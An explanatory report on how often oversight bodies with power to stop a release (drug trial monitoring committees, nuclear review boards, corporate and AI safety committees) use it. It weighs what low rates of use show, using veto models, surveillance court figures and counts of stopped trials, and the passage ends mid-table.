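# How often oversight bodies with the power to stop a release use it

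## What a release veto is and which bodies hold one

Organisations that run risky projects often set up a separate group to review them and give it some power to block them. Drug companies have committees that monitor the results of ongoing clinical trials, nuclear operators have boards that review plant safety, and company boards have committees that oversee risk. Some AI companies now have committees that review new models before public release.

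An oversight body's charter sets out its powers but doesn't show how often it uses them. That depends on whether anyone brings it the awkward cases and whether its members will object to the plans of people they know. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for example, announced in September 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee had authority to delay a model. More than a year later, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, Fortune (2025) reported. The public learned that the committee had formally requested a delay twice only when Kolter testified in a later court case, in testimony quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

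A release veto is a body's power to prevent, delay or end the release or continued use of a product, such as a drug under trial, an operating reactor or an AI model. The body may use this power through binding decisions or through advice that is nearly always followed. The definition is broad because one limited to bodies whose approval is legally required would leave out most of the committees people mean when they talk about independent safety oversight.

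### Four distinctions

Some oversight bodies make binding decisions, while others only advise whoever decides. A company can have both kinds. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which draws on several parts of the company, evaluates risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee, which consists of directors, has authority to delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. OpenAI (2025) described both bodies in a progress note for the Paris AI summit, which mentions a power to delay releases only for the committee.

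Bodies also differ in when they act. Some must approve a product before it can go ahead, while others can only stop what has already begun. Clinical trials have both kinds. An institutional review board (IRB), the ethics committee for research on people, has to approve a trial before it enrols anyone. A data monitoring committee reviews the results as they come in. The monitoring committee has better evidence. It sees interim results broken down by treatment, which an IRB generally does not, according to FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance from the US drug regulator. But by then patients are taking the drug and the money has been spent, so stopping the trial is more disruptive.

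Vetoes also differ in their default, meaning what happens if the body does nothing. The product is held back under a rule of "no release until approved" but can go out under "release unless stopped". The default is separate from the timing of the review, although reviews before release often end in a signature. A committee may see a model before launch and have only a right to object, and a trial already under way can contain an approval step. For short trials in which safety monitoring is critical, the FDA guidance suggests pauses before each increase in dose so that the monitoring committee can look at the data first.

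Finally, a power can be final or open to override, meaning that those in charge can go ahead against the body's advice or objection. All advice is open to override, so the distinction matters most for bodies whose decisions are binding. At the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government power utility, quality assurance staff may initiate a stop to work on a faulty item until someone has dealt with the fault. The stop binds the people doing the work. But under TVA's *Nuclear Quality Assurance Plan* (2024), the same staff report to the chief nuclear officer and act as that officer's representatives. The officer could presumably lift their orders, which would make those orders open to override.

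### What each body does

A data monitoring committee (DMC), or data and safety monitoring board (DSMB), is a group of experts that reviews a trial's accumulating results and advises the sponsor, the company or institution that runs the trial and is responsible for it, to continue, change or stop. The sponsor or the trial's steering committee generally appoints the members, who are mostly clinicians and trial experts and include a biostatistician. US rules require a DMC only for certain emergency research without patients' consent, although the FDA strongly recommends one where participants risk death or serious harm. The DMC is often the only group that can compare treated patients with controls while the trial runs, because a sponsor who knew the comparison might bias the trial, even unintentionally. A DMC can recommend stopping because the product does harm, does not work, or works so clearly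 that the trial has answered its question. It can also ask for further analyses, but it cannot order a stop, because under the guidance the final decision "is the sponsor's".

Nuclear plant operators set up two kinds of safety review board. The on-site board consists mainly of the plant's managers. Duke Power's *Selected Licensee Commitments Manual* (1996) describes one at the McGuire plant in North Carolina. The site vice president appointed its members, who included the station manager, the manager of engineering and their direct reports. The board reviewed proposed changes to the plant's licence, along with any test that affected nuclear safety and that the plant's existing safety documents did not address. When the plant meant to keep running despite an equipment problem, the board also reviewed the justification, which is about as close as such a board comes to considering a shutdown.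 It recommended approval or disapproval of each item to the station manager, who was one of its members. At Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, the station superintendent chaired the board whose function was to "advise the Station Superintendent", according to plant rules in the files of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator.

An off-site board is further removed from the plant and includes people from outside it. Holtec, which operates the Palisades plant in Michigan, says its board is made up of senior experts and executives from inside and outside the company. They periodically review the plant, examine significant events and proposed design changes, and report their assessment to senior executives. The three members Holtec lists have all held senior posts elsewhere in the nuclear industry. Holtec's description doesn't include a power to order a shutdown, which lies with the plant's management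 and the regulator. Not every operator wants its licence to require an off-site board. *Streamlined Use of Off-Site Review Committee*, a bulletin from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, set out a plan to remove the licensing requirement and then reduce the board to what the industry's own performance standards require.

A corporate risk committee is a group of directors appointed by a company's board to oversee risk. It usually asks management for reports, questions them, and takes its concerns to the full board. TVA's Operations and Nuclear Oversight Committee is of this general type, though it goes by a different name. TVA says it "oversees operational performance and planning", including major projects, inspections and regulatory compliance. Such a committee oversees nearly everything but approves very little. Products do not go through it one by one, and many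 directors would say they should not, since running the business is management's job. The full board can stop a product because management answers to it, and it would have that power even without the committee.

AI companies' safety committees are newer, and descriptions of the power held by OpenAI's committee differ. The company announced the committee in May 2024 and decided that September to make it an independent committee of the board. The September announcement, *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), named four members and provided for company leaders to brief them on the safety tests of major models. It gave the power to delay a release to the committee "along with the full board". A stronger version of this power followed in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit parent. The California Attorney General's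 *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company places the committee under the nonprofit's board. It provides for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security, and it confirms that the committee may halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter described the power more mildly to the press that autumn, saying the committee could "request delays".

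These are three different powers. If the committee must approve a release, the release can't go ahead until it does. If the committee may delay a release, the release goes ahead unless it acts. If it may only make a request, someone else decides. The contract would show which power the committee has, but as of September 2026 OpenAI had not published the relevant terms, as Not For Private Gain pointed out, nor explained which decisions it counts as concerning safety and security.

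The table places each body on the four distinctions.

| Body | Binding or advisory | When it acts | If it does nothing | Who can go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data monitoring committee | Advisory | While the trial runs | The trial continues | The sponsor |
| On-site nuclear board | Advisory | Before licence changes and some tests; after incidents | The change waits for a review; the plant runs on | The station manager |
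| Off-site nuclear board | Advisory | Mainly in periodic reviews | The plant runs on | Senior executives |
| Corporate risk committee | Oversees; rarely approves products | No fixed point | The product goes out | Management or the full board |
| AI safety committee (OpenAI's) | Binding, on the California terms | Before release | Unclear | Nobody, on the California terms |

Most of these bodies do not hold a strict veto, meaning a binding decision that nobody can set aside. DMCs and nuclear boards only advise, and most risk committees do not even advise on particular products. Only the AI committee comes close to holding a strict veto, and only on the broadest reading of its powers. The on-site nuclear board is a partial case, though calling it a "gate" can obscure this. At McGuire, a licence change could not go forward until the committee had reviewed it, but the committee only made a recommendation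 and the station manager gave the approval.

### Two hard cases

The definition of a release veto is meant to include a data monitoring committee (DMC) whose sponsor has followed every recommendation it ever made. Such a committee has no formal power to stop the trial, but in effect it can end it, and a definition that ignored this would miss much of the real control over clinical trials. Sponsors also have good reason to comply. The committee has seen how the treated patients compare with the controls, and a sponsor who overrules it does so without having seen that comparison. If the advice concerns serious harm, the sponsor must also investigate whether it has something to report to the FDA.

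Managers may also follow a body's advice every time even though it has no veto. At Peach Bottom the superintendent chaired the committee that advised the superintendent, so one would expect its advice to prevail nearly every time. A committee of subordinates would build up just as good a record if it recommended only what it guessed the manager would accept. The definition should therefore count compliance as evidence of a veto only where the body objected and the people in charge wanted to go ahead but gave way. If an adviser has never objected, even a hundred accepted approvals do not show whether it holds a release veto.

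A committee with an unqualified written right to block a release holds a release veto even if the chief executive can dismiss its members the next day and appoint more agreeable people. The product still stays unreleased until the new members vote. But the chief executive can override the veto by replacing the members, so it is roughly as strong as the obstacles to replacing them, such as the time it takes to find new people, resignations, bad press, and perhaps questions from a regulator. Where dismissal is quick and quiet, the veto may be worth close to nothing.

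The rules on removing members are part of the veto power, even though they usually appear in a different paragraph from the one that grants it. The FDA guidance recommends that a DMC's charter include procedures for removing members or disbanding the committee, and for telling the agency what changed and why. A sponsor who follows that advice can still remove a troublesome committee but has to tell the FDA. Under OpenAI's agreement with California, the nonprofit must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the agreement has no rule on who may remove a member or on what grounds. Delaware's attorney general is also to receive notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). It is hard to tell whether replacing one committee member would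 count, so OpenAI could perhaps change who sits on the committee without warning anyone.

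## What a low rate of use can and cannot show

Coast IRB, an American company that reviewed clinical trials for a fee, rejected one of the 356 proposals it considered over five years, according to data presented at a congressional hearing in March 2009. Its rate of use was therefore about 0.3%. Bart Stupak, who chaired the hearing, said the subcommittee wanted to know whether such boards were "rubberstamping research studies" (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit*, 2012). The low rate is consistent with rubber-stamping, but it could also mean that sponsors knew what an ethics board would accept and submitted nothing else.

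### The argument that an unused veto is an ornament

Spelled out, the critic's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A fair number of the products that came before the body were unsafe enough to call for a stop.
2. A body willing and able to use its veto would have stopped many of them.
3. The body stopped almost none.
4. So the body is unwilling or unable to use its veto, which is an ornament.

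The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 2 is hard to dispute. Premise 3 depends heavily on how the counting was done. But the argument is most likely to fail at premise 1, that unsafe products reach the body. Critics tend to assume this, and the rate of use is no evidence for it. The makers may be careful people who would have produced safe products anyway. Or they may have dealt with unsafe products before the review because they expected the body to object, in which case the veto had an effect before any vote.

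### The argument that the veto works in advance

The second possibility is the anticipation effect: makers fix, delay or withdraw products before review because they expect an objection. A defender of the body can build a rival argument on it:

1. Makers lose time and money when the body stops a product, so they want to avoid a stop.
2. They can tell roughly what the body would object to.
3. They believe that it really would object, and that its objection would hold.
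4. So they fix, delay or withdraw most of their unsafe products before review.
5. So few unsafe products reach the body, and it rarely has to stop one.

The political scientist Carl Friedrich gave an early version of this argument in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937). He recounts that somebody once asked Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, how far public opinion influenced foreign policy. Crowe could name only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which the public had forced the Foreign Office to change course. Friedrich thought this badly understated the public's influence. Officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to a move, and because they guessed correctly, they seldom had to reverse themselves. Friedrich's graver example is Britain's hesitation before the First World War. Lord Grey, the foreign secretary, believed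 the cabinet would have to resign if it announced it was ready to fight alongside France and Russia, so Britain left its position unclear.

Friedrich called the general principle the rule of anticipated reactions. It is narrower than these stories suggest. It applies only when an observer has seen "one or more instances" of a reversal, in which case whoever forced the reversal probably influences many other decisions too. The Venezuela dispute meets that condition, but the rule can't be used to defend a committee that has never stopped anything.

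The defender's argument is most likely to fail at premise 3. The most obvious reason for makers to believe a body would use its veto is that it has done so before. They might also have seen a similar body stop a competitor, or know the members and think them stubborn. But a defender who credits a never-used veto with an anticipation effect ought to explain why makers fear it.

Premise 4 can also be false. A maker who expects an objection can fix the problem or hide it. Both produce a low rate of use, and they look the same from outside.

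Political scientists have since formalised the logic for the US president's veto over bills from Congress. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) places policies on a line and assumes that each side prefers the policy closer to its own favourite. Suppose current law is at 0, Congress wants 1 and the president wants 0.25. If Congress cannot override a veto, the president will accept any bill between 0 and 0.5, because it is at least as close to 0.25 as current law is, and will veto any other. If Congress knows this, it sends a bill at 0.5 and the president signs it. The president vetoes nothing, but the power to veto has still halved the change Congress wanted. Cameron and McCarty conclude that one can infer nothing about the veto's power from how often presidents use it.

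Vetoes occur in their model when Congress is unsure which kind of president it faces. Suppose the president may instead be a moderate who wants 0.6 and would accept a bill at 1. Congress can propose 0.5, which either president would accept, or risk proposing 1. With these numbers, it proposes 1 when it puts the chance of facing the tougher president below one half, and the bill is vetoed if the president turns out to be the tougher one. A veto therefore requires both a disagreement and a misjudgement. If oversight bodies work in a similar way, a strict body whose standards everyone knows will stop fewer products than an equally strict one whose standards makers have to guess.

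The model also supports part of the critic's case. When Congress has the votes to override a veto, Cameron and McCarty assume that the president signs the bill, because even a small penalty for being overridden makes a futile veto unattractive. Again no veto occurs, but this time the president has given way. A committee of subordinates gives way in the same sense if it recommends only what its manager will accept, so a series of approvals doesn't show whether the committee or the manager anticipated the other's response.

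### Two bodies with the same rate

A little algebra makes the ambiguity exact. Let u be the share of products that would be unsafe if no veto existed. Makers fix or withdraw a share d of those in anticipation, which leaves u(1 − d) unsafe at review. The body stops an unsafe product with probability s and a safe one with probability f. Then:

rate of use = u(1 − d)s + [1 − u(1 − d)]f

The rate at which an oversight body stops releases counts both the unsafe products it catches and the safe products it stops by mistake. The rate alone is not enough to work out what share of products were unsafe, how often the body catches unsafe products, or how often it stops safe ones.

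Suppose that ten of 100 products would be unsafe if the body had no veto (u = 0.1), and that the body never stops a safe product (f = 0). If makers fear the body and deal with eight of the ten before review (d = 0.8), two unsafe products reach it. If it catches half of the unsafe products it reviews (s = 0.5), it stops one and misses one. If makers instead fix nothing (d = 0) and the body catches only a tenth of the unsafe products (s = 0.1), all ten reach it, and it stops one and misses nine.

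The rate of use is 1% in both versions. In the first, the veto keeps nine unsafe products from the public, eight of them before any vote, and in the second it keeps only one from the public. The table also includes a body that catches every unsafe product but sees very few, because the makers were careful to begin with.

| | Feared body | Weak body | Careful makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe if no veto existed | 10 | 10 | 1 |
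| Fixed or withdrawn in anticipation | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe at review | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Stops | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missed stops | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Rate of use | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The example simplifies in two ways. It counts all 100 products, although a withdrawn product never comes to review. If the makers in the first column had withdrawn all eight, the body would have reviewed 92 products and its rate would be 1.1%. The example also treats d and s as independent, but in practice makers have little reason to fix anything for a body that catches only one unsafe product in ten. A high d could outlast a fall in s, for example after the members who earned the body its reputation had left, but probably not for long.

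Setting f to zero is a generous assumption. A body that stopped one safe product in a hundred and no unsafe ones would do no good, yet its rate in the second version would be 0.9%, close to the other rates. So a stop is not automatically evidence of good oversight, and a high rate may only mean that the body is bad at telling safe products from unsafe ones.

### What the count leaves out

A reported rate of use is often wrong, usually because of the denominator. For example, two official sets of figures cover the same year at the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on US government requests to spy on suspected foreign agents. In one of them, the Department of Justice (2026) counts 254 final applications in 2025, 250 of them for electronic surveillance. The government withdrew none of the 250, and the court approved surveillance in all of them, modifying its orders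 in eight.

But the government has to submit a proposed application at least seven days before the final one, and the administrative office of the federal courts counts the proposed applications. Of 257 proposals, the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. It therefore denied 1.2% in full, and did not grant 39% as proposed. There were three more proposals than final applications, presumably because the three denied in full never became final applications.

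A denominator can also mix trivial cases with important ones. Charles Cameron, who co-developed the bargaining model, reports that presidents vetoed about 2% of all bills that Congress passed between 1945 and 1992. The share reached 20% for very important bills in periods when the president's opponents controlled Congress. In *The Presidential Veto*, Cameron illustrates the problem with two vetoes that Harry Truman issued a week apart in June 1947. Each counts as one veto, though one blocked a payment to the guardian of a boy named Hunter Hoagland and the other was a failed attempt to block the Taft–Hartley Act, among the most important American labour laws of the century. Similarly, a safety committee that approves 95 minor updates and stops one of five major launches has a rate of 1% across all releases and 20% among major launches.

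Counts of stopped releases often leave out conditions and delays. US competition authorities rarely block a merger outright because companies usually restructure a challenged merger and then go ahead, as Wollmann (2018) explains in the *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"*. A count of blocked mergers would therefore miss most of what the authorities do. Even the fuller version of the surveillance court's figures has a similar gap. In its report for 2024, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts a modification only when somebody changed the proposed order, so it leaves out facts that the government added to the application itself in response to the court's questions. Counting every condition as a stop would overstate how often oversight bodies use their power, since a condition can be a formality. It is better to report stops, conditions and delays separately.

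Secrecy can hide how often a body used its power or how many cases it reviewed, and the rate can't be calculated without both. The same report on 2024 lists three modified certifications under one surveillance law but not how many the government submitted, because that number was classified. The two delay requests by OpenAI's committee that emerged in court also came without the total number of reviews. The cases that become public are also unlikely to be typical, because disputes over a release are more likely to make news than routine approvals.

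Many oversight bodies have existed for only a few years and reviewed a couple of dozen products, so a low rate of use may be due to chance. If a body has a fixed chance π of stopping each product, independently of the others, the chance that it stops none in n reviews is (1 − π)ⁿ. The usual upper limit for π is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, written for small medical trials, gives this limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A body with no stops in 20 reviews might therefore have a true rate anywhere from zero to 13.9%. Even a body that stops one product in ten would have about a 12% chance of stopping none in 20 reviews.

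*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that when more than about 30 reviews have produced no stops, the upper limit on the true stop rate is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of reviews. It therefore takes about 300 reviews without a stop to bring the limit down to 1%. The formula assumes that reviews are independent, but real ones aren't. The same members often look at successive versions of one product, and twenty such reviews may contain much less information than the formula assumes. Coast had one rejection in 356, and the same kind of calculation puts the upper limit on its true rate at about 1.3%, so its rate really was low, though this doesn't show whether it should have been higher.

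### Evidence that separates a feared body from a weak one

The feared body and the weak one differ most in their number of missed stops, which are cases the body let through although the evidence available at the time called for stopping them. In the worked example, the feared body misses one stop for every stop it makes, and the weak body misses nine. That ratio depends only on s, so it measures the body's vigilance regardless of how the makers behave.

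One way to find out whether an oversight body misses products it should stop is to send it a bad one. In 2008 and 2009, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tested three commercial review boards this way. They invented a device to help women heal after surgery, gave it features of devices that the FDA treats as posing significant risk, forged a researcher's credentials, and sent the boards a plan to test it on people. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, reports that two boards rejected the plan, and a member of one called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board, whose minutes described the device as "probably very safe", approved the plan unanimously after minor edits.

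The third board, Coast's, approved the study. At the hearing, Stupak said that nobody at Coast had looked at the data behind the safety claims, and that the chair had voted yes without reading the full protocol. One doctor on the board wondered whether the FDA had cleared the product, as the application stated, but told colleagues that the answer would not change the recommendation. Five months after the approval, when the congressional committee asked for documents, Coast's staff worked out within a few hours that the study was a sham.

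One planted protocol is not enough to estimate s for Coast, and GAO had picked three boards with relatively light paperwork, so they were not a fair sample of the industry. The way Coast reviewed the protocol is more damaging than its vote, because a board whose members don't check the data will presumably miss most of what is wrong with a proposal. The test also weakens the defence that sponsors sent Coast only safe proposals because they feared a rejection. Coast advertised its speed to prospective customers and mailed out a coupon for a free review, so sponsors seem to have had little to fear. Most of the other proposals may still have been safe, since the test is evidence of how Coast reviewed proposals and doesn't show how many should have been stopped.

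Few oversight bodies will ever be tested with a deliberately flawed product, so most missed stops come to light years later, through accidents, recalls and lawsuits. An unsafe release counts as a missed stop only if the product showed signs of trouble at review, and hindsight makes those signs look clearer than they were. A low count of missed stops is also ambiguous, because it could mean that makers fear the body or that they would be careful without it.

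Overrides are useful because each one shows that the body objected when those in charge wanted to go ahead. Cameron reports that Congress tried to override about half of the vetoes it could, and succeeded in about 45% of those attempts, so nearly four in five of these vetoes stood. That share is a far better measure of the president's power than the 2% veto rate. For a safety body, the corresponding figure is the share of its objections that held, which nobody can calculate if the body has never objected.

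A withdrawn submission can be a stop that never reached a vote. The Administrative Office treats an application as denied if the government drops it after learning that the court would not grant it. That seems the right rule for other bodies too, because without it boards that did their job can look idle. For example, GAO withdrew its protocol from the two boards that had turned it down, and a register of final outcomes might have listed both as withdrawals rather than rejections. But makers also withdraw products for commercial reasons, and some take a rejected plan to a more lenient reviewer. A withdrawal should count in a body's favour only if it followed a warning and the product didn't come back unchanged elsewhere.

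Changes made before the final decision are most relevant to the anticipation effect. In a letter to Congress, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2013) reported that 24.4% of the matters submitted between July and September of that year had changed substantively because of its intervention, either in the information the government provided or in the powers granted. The published approval figures had left out applications that the government altered or held back before final submission. These changes show that the court did more than approve applications, but they came after it had seen a draft, so they don't measure what the government left out of the draft because it anticipated the court's response. Evidence of such omissions would be in the maker's own files, such as a record of an abandoned design or of a launch date that moved after someone asked what the oversight body would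 think.

The clearest way to test whether a rarely used power to block deters people is to remove it and see how they behave. Cameron points out that nobody can run this test on the presidency, because no president has lacked the veto. A change in US merger law came close to one. Companies had to notify the government before buying a business with assets above $10 million, and in 2001 the threshold rose to $50 million (American Economic Association, 2019). *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) found that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the lighter scrutiny. The prospect of review before 2001 had therefore deterred mergers that a count of blocked deals would have missed.

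Not every merger between competitors does harm, and competition authorities can take companies to court, which a company's own safety committee usually can't. The result shows that an anticipation effect can be large, but it gives little idea of how large the effect would be for a weaker body. A similar comparison might be possible wherever some products have to go to a committee and others fall just under the threshold. If makers are noticeably less careful with the exempt products, the committee has an effect even if it has never stopped anything.

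## How often drug trial monitoring committees stop trials

Drug trials are better documented than most of the work that oversight bodies review. Sponsors enter them in public registries, ethics committees keep the protocols, and journals publish many of the results, so researchers can count how many trials end early and why. The share of trials that ended early for harm, benefit or futility (little prospect of a useful result) was about 18% in one sample, 8% in another and less than 1% in a third. Stops for harm, the closest equivalent to blocking an unsafe product, accounted for less than 4% of trials in all three samples.

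### From open session to recommendation

A typical data monitoring committee (DMC) has three to six members and meets every three or six months, in person or by phone. *Data Monitoring Committees Project Expert Meeting* (2015) describes the usual procedure. It is a set of slides from a workshop run by the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a partnership of regulators, companies, universities and patient groups. Before the trial's first interim results arrive, the members approve a charter that sets out what data they will see and how they will make decisions. A statistical centre then prepares a report for them.

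The meeting begins with an open session, which the sponsor's staff can attend. Attendees discuss matters such as recruitment, data quality and whether the trial sites are following the protocol, but nobody presents results by treatment group.

The sponsor's staff then leave and the closed session begins. The chair asks whether anyone's conflicts of interest have changed since the last meeting. The centre's statistician presents the deaths and side effects in each group, usually along with any signs of benefit. Members who see something odd can ask for another analysis or call an extra meeting. The sponsor doesn't learn about requests for more analysis. This matters because the company would learn a lot about the results from a sudden request for a breakdown of heart attacks.

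The members decide by vote or by consensus, as the charter specifies. Most charters include statistical guidelines for stopping but leave room for judgement. The committee sends its recommendation to the sponsor or to the trial's steering committee. If it recommends continuing the trial, the sponsor may learn little else.

At each meeting, the committee decides whether the trial continues. A three-year trial with a meeting every six months has about six meetings, so if 4% of such trials were stopped for harm, committees would have stopped a trial at only about 0.7% of meetings. Researchers have generally calculated the rate per trial.

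### Torcetrapib

Pfizer developed torcetrapib to raise HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and expected to earn billions from it. Its main trial enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. Half took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, and half took atorvastatin alone. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) reported in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* that HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group after a year.

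The board monitoring Pfizer's torcetrapib trial received a safety report every month and a fuller analysis every quarter. In the last week of November 2006, a Pfizer executive told investors that the company was preparing to apply for approval, according to Patient Care's *Mortality in Phase III Trial Pulls Plug on HDL-Booster*. The board then found that 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group, and recommended ending the trial. Pfizer said it learned of the recommendation on 2 December. It announced the same day that it was stopping all torcetrapib trials, and it soon abandoned the drug.

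The 31 extra deaths were about four for every thousand patients on the drug, too few for any single hospital to have noticed. Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) reported that none of the 148 trial patients at one London centre died. Seeing the difference required the combined figures for both groups, which nobody at Pfizer had.

The difference was also fairly unlikely to be due to chance. If torcetrapib had no effect on survival, each of the 133 deaths would be about equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least as uneven as 82 to 51 would occur a little less than 1% of the time. That overstates the certainty somewhat, because a board that checks the data every month is more likely to see an uneven split by chance at some point. But the difference persisted in the complete data. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation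 of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) lists 49 deaths from cardiovascular causes on torcetrapib and 35 without it, and 40 and 20 from other causes. The risk of death was 58% higher on the drug, with a margin of error from 14% to 119%.

About a month before the trial stopped, the board had told Pfizer there was no reason to end it. Perhaps the board should have stopped the trial then, or perhaps the deaths were much closer to even between the groups at the time. Medical Xpress gives no figures for that earlier review, so it is hard to tell which.

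The board's advice worked as a veto here, since Pfizer plainly wanted to continue the trial. The company followed the advice within a day, even though the trial alone was costing $800 million, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Pfizer withdraws heart drug* (2006). Still, few companies would keep giving patients a drug after their own board said it seemed to be killing people. A sponsor might well argue with a board that had weaker evidence or was worried about a less serious side effect.

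Stops for futility are less dramatic. Eli Lilly later tested evacetrapib, which works the same way as torcetrapib. *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* reports that the board recommended ending the trial after 1,363 of the 1,670 heart attacks, strokes and similar events that the investigators had planned to wait for. Such events had occurred in 12.9% of patients on the drug and 12.8% of those on placebo. Stopping spared patients some further months on an ineffective drug, but the trial had already recorded about four-fifths of the planned number of events.

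### Stops among published trials

Tharmanathan, Calvert and colleagues (2008) made one of the larger counts of trials stopped early, in *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations*. They searched eight leading medical journals for randomised trials published between June 2000 and May 2005 and found 1,772. Of these, 586 reported a data monitoring committee or an interim analysis, meaning a look at the results before the trial ended. Of those 586 trials, 457 ran to their planned end or beyond, 53 stopped early for benefit, 22 for harm, 28 for futility and 26 for other reasons.

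Of the 586 trials, 103 (17.6%) were stopped for one of the three reasons a DMC would normally give. This percentage only approximates how often DMCs stop trials, because no committee was mentioned for 116 of them. If all 103 stops had occurred in the other 470 trials, the rate would be 22%, but the true rate is presumably lower.

A sample of this kind can make stopping look more or less common than it is. Leading journals like to publish striking results, such as a trial that ended early because the treatment worked so well. Researchers are also more likely to mention a committee that stopped their trial than one that let it continue unchanged. However, many trials that end early are never published in a journal. Williams, Tse and colleagues (2015), in *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database*, looked for publications from 193 trials that had ended because of the data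 they had collected, and found the main results of only 88.

Committees also acted to protect participants without stopping trials. Tharmanathan and colleagues found recommendations or changes of this kind in 46 trials. For example, the committee for a trial of antibiotics for children with severe pneumonia recommended wider exclusion criteria to keep out children with undiagnosed HIV. There were about twice as many of these conditions as stops for harm.

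Smaller interventions can also do damage. The CAPRICORN trial tested carvedilol, a heart drug, in patients who had had a heart attack. Its monitoring committee noted that fewer patients were dying than expected, so the trial could not finish as designed. In response, the steering committee added a second main measure, deaths and hospital admissions combined, and tightened the threshold for deaths alone from a p-value (roughly, the chance of such a difference if the drug did nothing) of 0.05 to 0.005. The final p-value for deaths was 0.03, which would have met the original threshold but missed the new one.

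### Following trials from their protocols

Sampling trials from their protocols avoids the influence of journals' choices about which trials to publish. In *An analysis of protocols and publications*, Stegert, Kasenda and colleagues (2016) took 894 trials that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. They used the committees' files, publications and a survey of investigators to trace what had happened to the trials by 2013. Only 515 had led to a full journal article, and the outcome of 70 remained unclear.

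Investigators discontinued 249 of the trials, or 28%, most often because they could not recruit enough patients. Only 70, or 7.8% of all the trials, ended mainly because of harm (24), benefit (9) or futility (37).

Trials stopped for benefit made up 9% of the published trials but only 1% of the protocols. The rates for harm (3.8% and 2.7%) and futility (4.8% and 4.1%) were much closer. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, because the published one includes only trials that reported a DMC or an interim analysis, and most of the protocols provided for neither. But that difference should raise all three rates in the published sample, not just the rate for benefit. The most likely explanation for most of the gap in stops for benefit is that leading journals prefer to publish favorable results.

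Stegert and colleagues also found that 37 of the 46 trials that stopped for benefit or futility had no planned interim analysis or stopping rule for that purpose. They excluded trials that stopped for harm, on the grounds that nobody can plan for unexpected harm. Some of the 37 trials had planned an analysis for a different purpose, and others may have had no committee, so the finding doesn't mean that 37 committees ignored their charters. Some decisions that investigators attributed to futility could also have been commercial.

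Planned committees cannot have made all 70 stops, either. The protocols planned a committee for 257 trials, and only 63 of those ended early for any reason. So at least seven of the 70 stops were in trials with no planned committee. The sponsor or the investigators must have stopped those trials without one, unless they set up a committee later.

### Registry counts

Registries cover far more trials in much less detail. *Data monitoring committees in pediatric randomized controlled trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Machado, Mainoli and colleagues, 2023) examined 13,928 trials in children that sponsors entered in the main American registry between 2008 and 2021. Sponsors reported a data monitoring committee (DMC) for 5,529 of these trials and halted 682 of the 13,928. Among the halted trials, 15.7% of those with a DMC ended because of the trial's own data, compared with 7.3% of those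 without.

The first percentage is easy to misread as a rate of use. Its denominator is halted trials, and most trials are never halted. The published figures allow an estimate of the rate for all registered trials with a DMC:

- 45.9% of the 682 halted trials had a DMC, which is about 313.
- 15.7% of those 313 ended because of the data, which is about 49.
- 49 out of 5,529 is 0.9%.

Even this figure slightly understates how often committees stop trials, because about a quarter of all the registered trials were still running and could yet be halted. Among trials with a DMC, about 2,960 had finished as planned and 313 had been halted. The 49 trials make up 1.5% of that total of roughly 3,280.

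The low rate partly reflects the kinds of trial in the registry. Almost a quarter of the 13,928 trials tested behavioural treatments, and half had 90 participants or fewer. A committee monitoring a small trial of a reading programme has little reason to stop it and few deaths or injuries to learn from. The registry form also has only a yes-or-no box for whether a trial has a DMC. A "yes" can mean an outside committee or a group of the sponsor's own employees, and the box is blank in 11% of the records.

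Published trials in children again give a much higher figure. Fernandes, van der Lee and Offringa (2009), in *A systematic review of the reporting of Data Monitoring Committees' roles*, found 89 trials in eight journals that mentioned a DMC, of which 21 (24%) had ended early for various reasons. The comparable registry figure, also for any reason, is about 10% of the trials that were no longer running.

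The total number of terminated trials is a poor guide to how often committees stop trials, because many end for other reasons. Williams and colleagues classified the reasons for ending 905 trials, out of 7,646 with results in the same registry. Only 193 ended because of their data, which is 21% of the terminations and 2.5% of all the trials. Another 350 ended because of slow recruitment.

| Study | Trials | Ended early for any reason | Benefit | Harm | Futility |
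|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tharmanathan and colleagues | 586 published, with a DMC or interim analysis | 129 (22%) | 53 (9.0%) | 22 (3.8%) | 28 (4.8%) |
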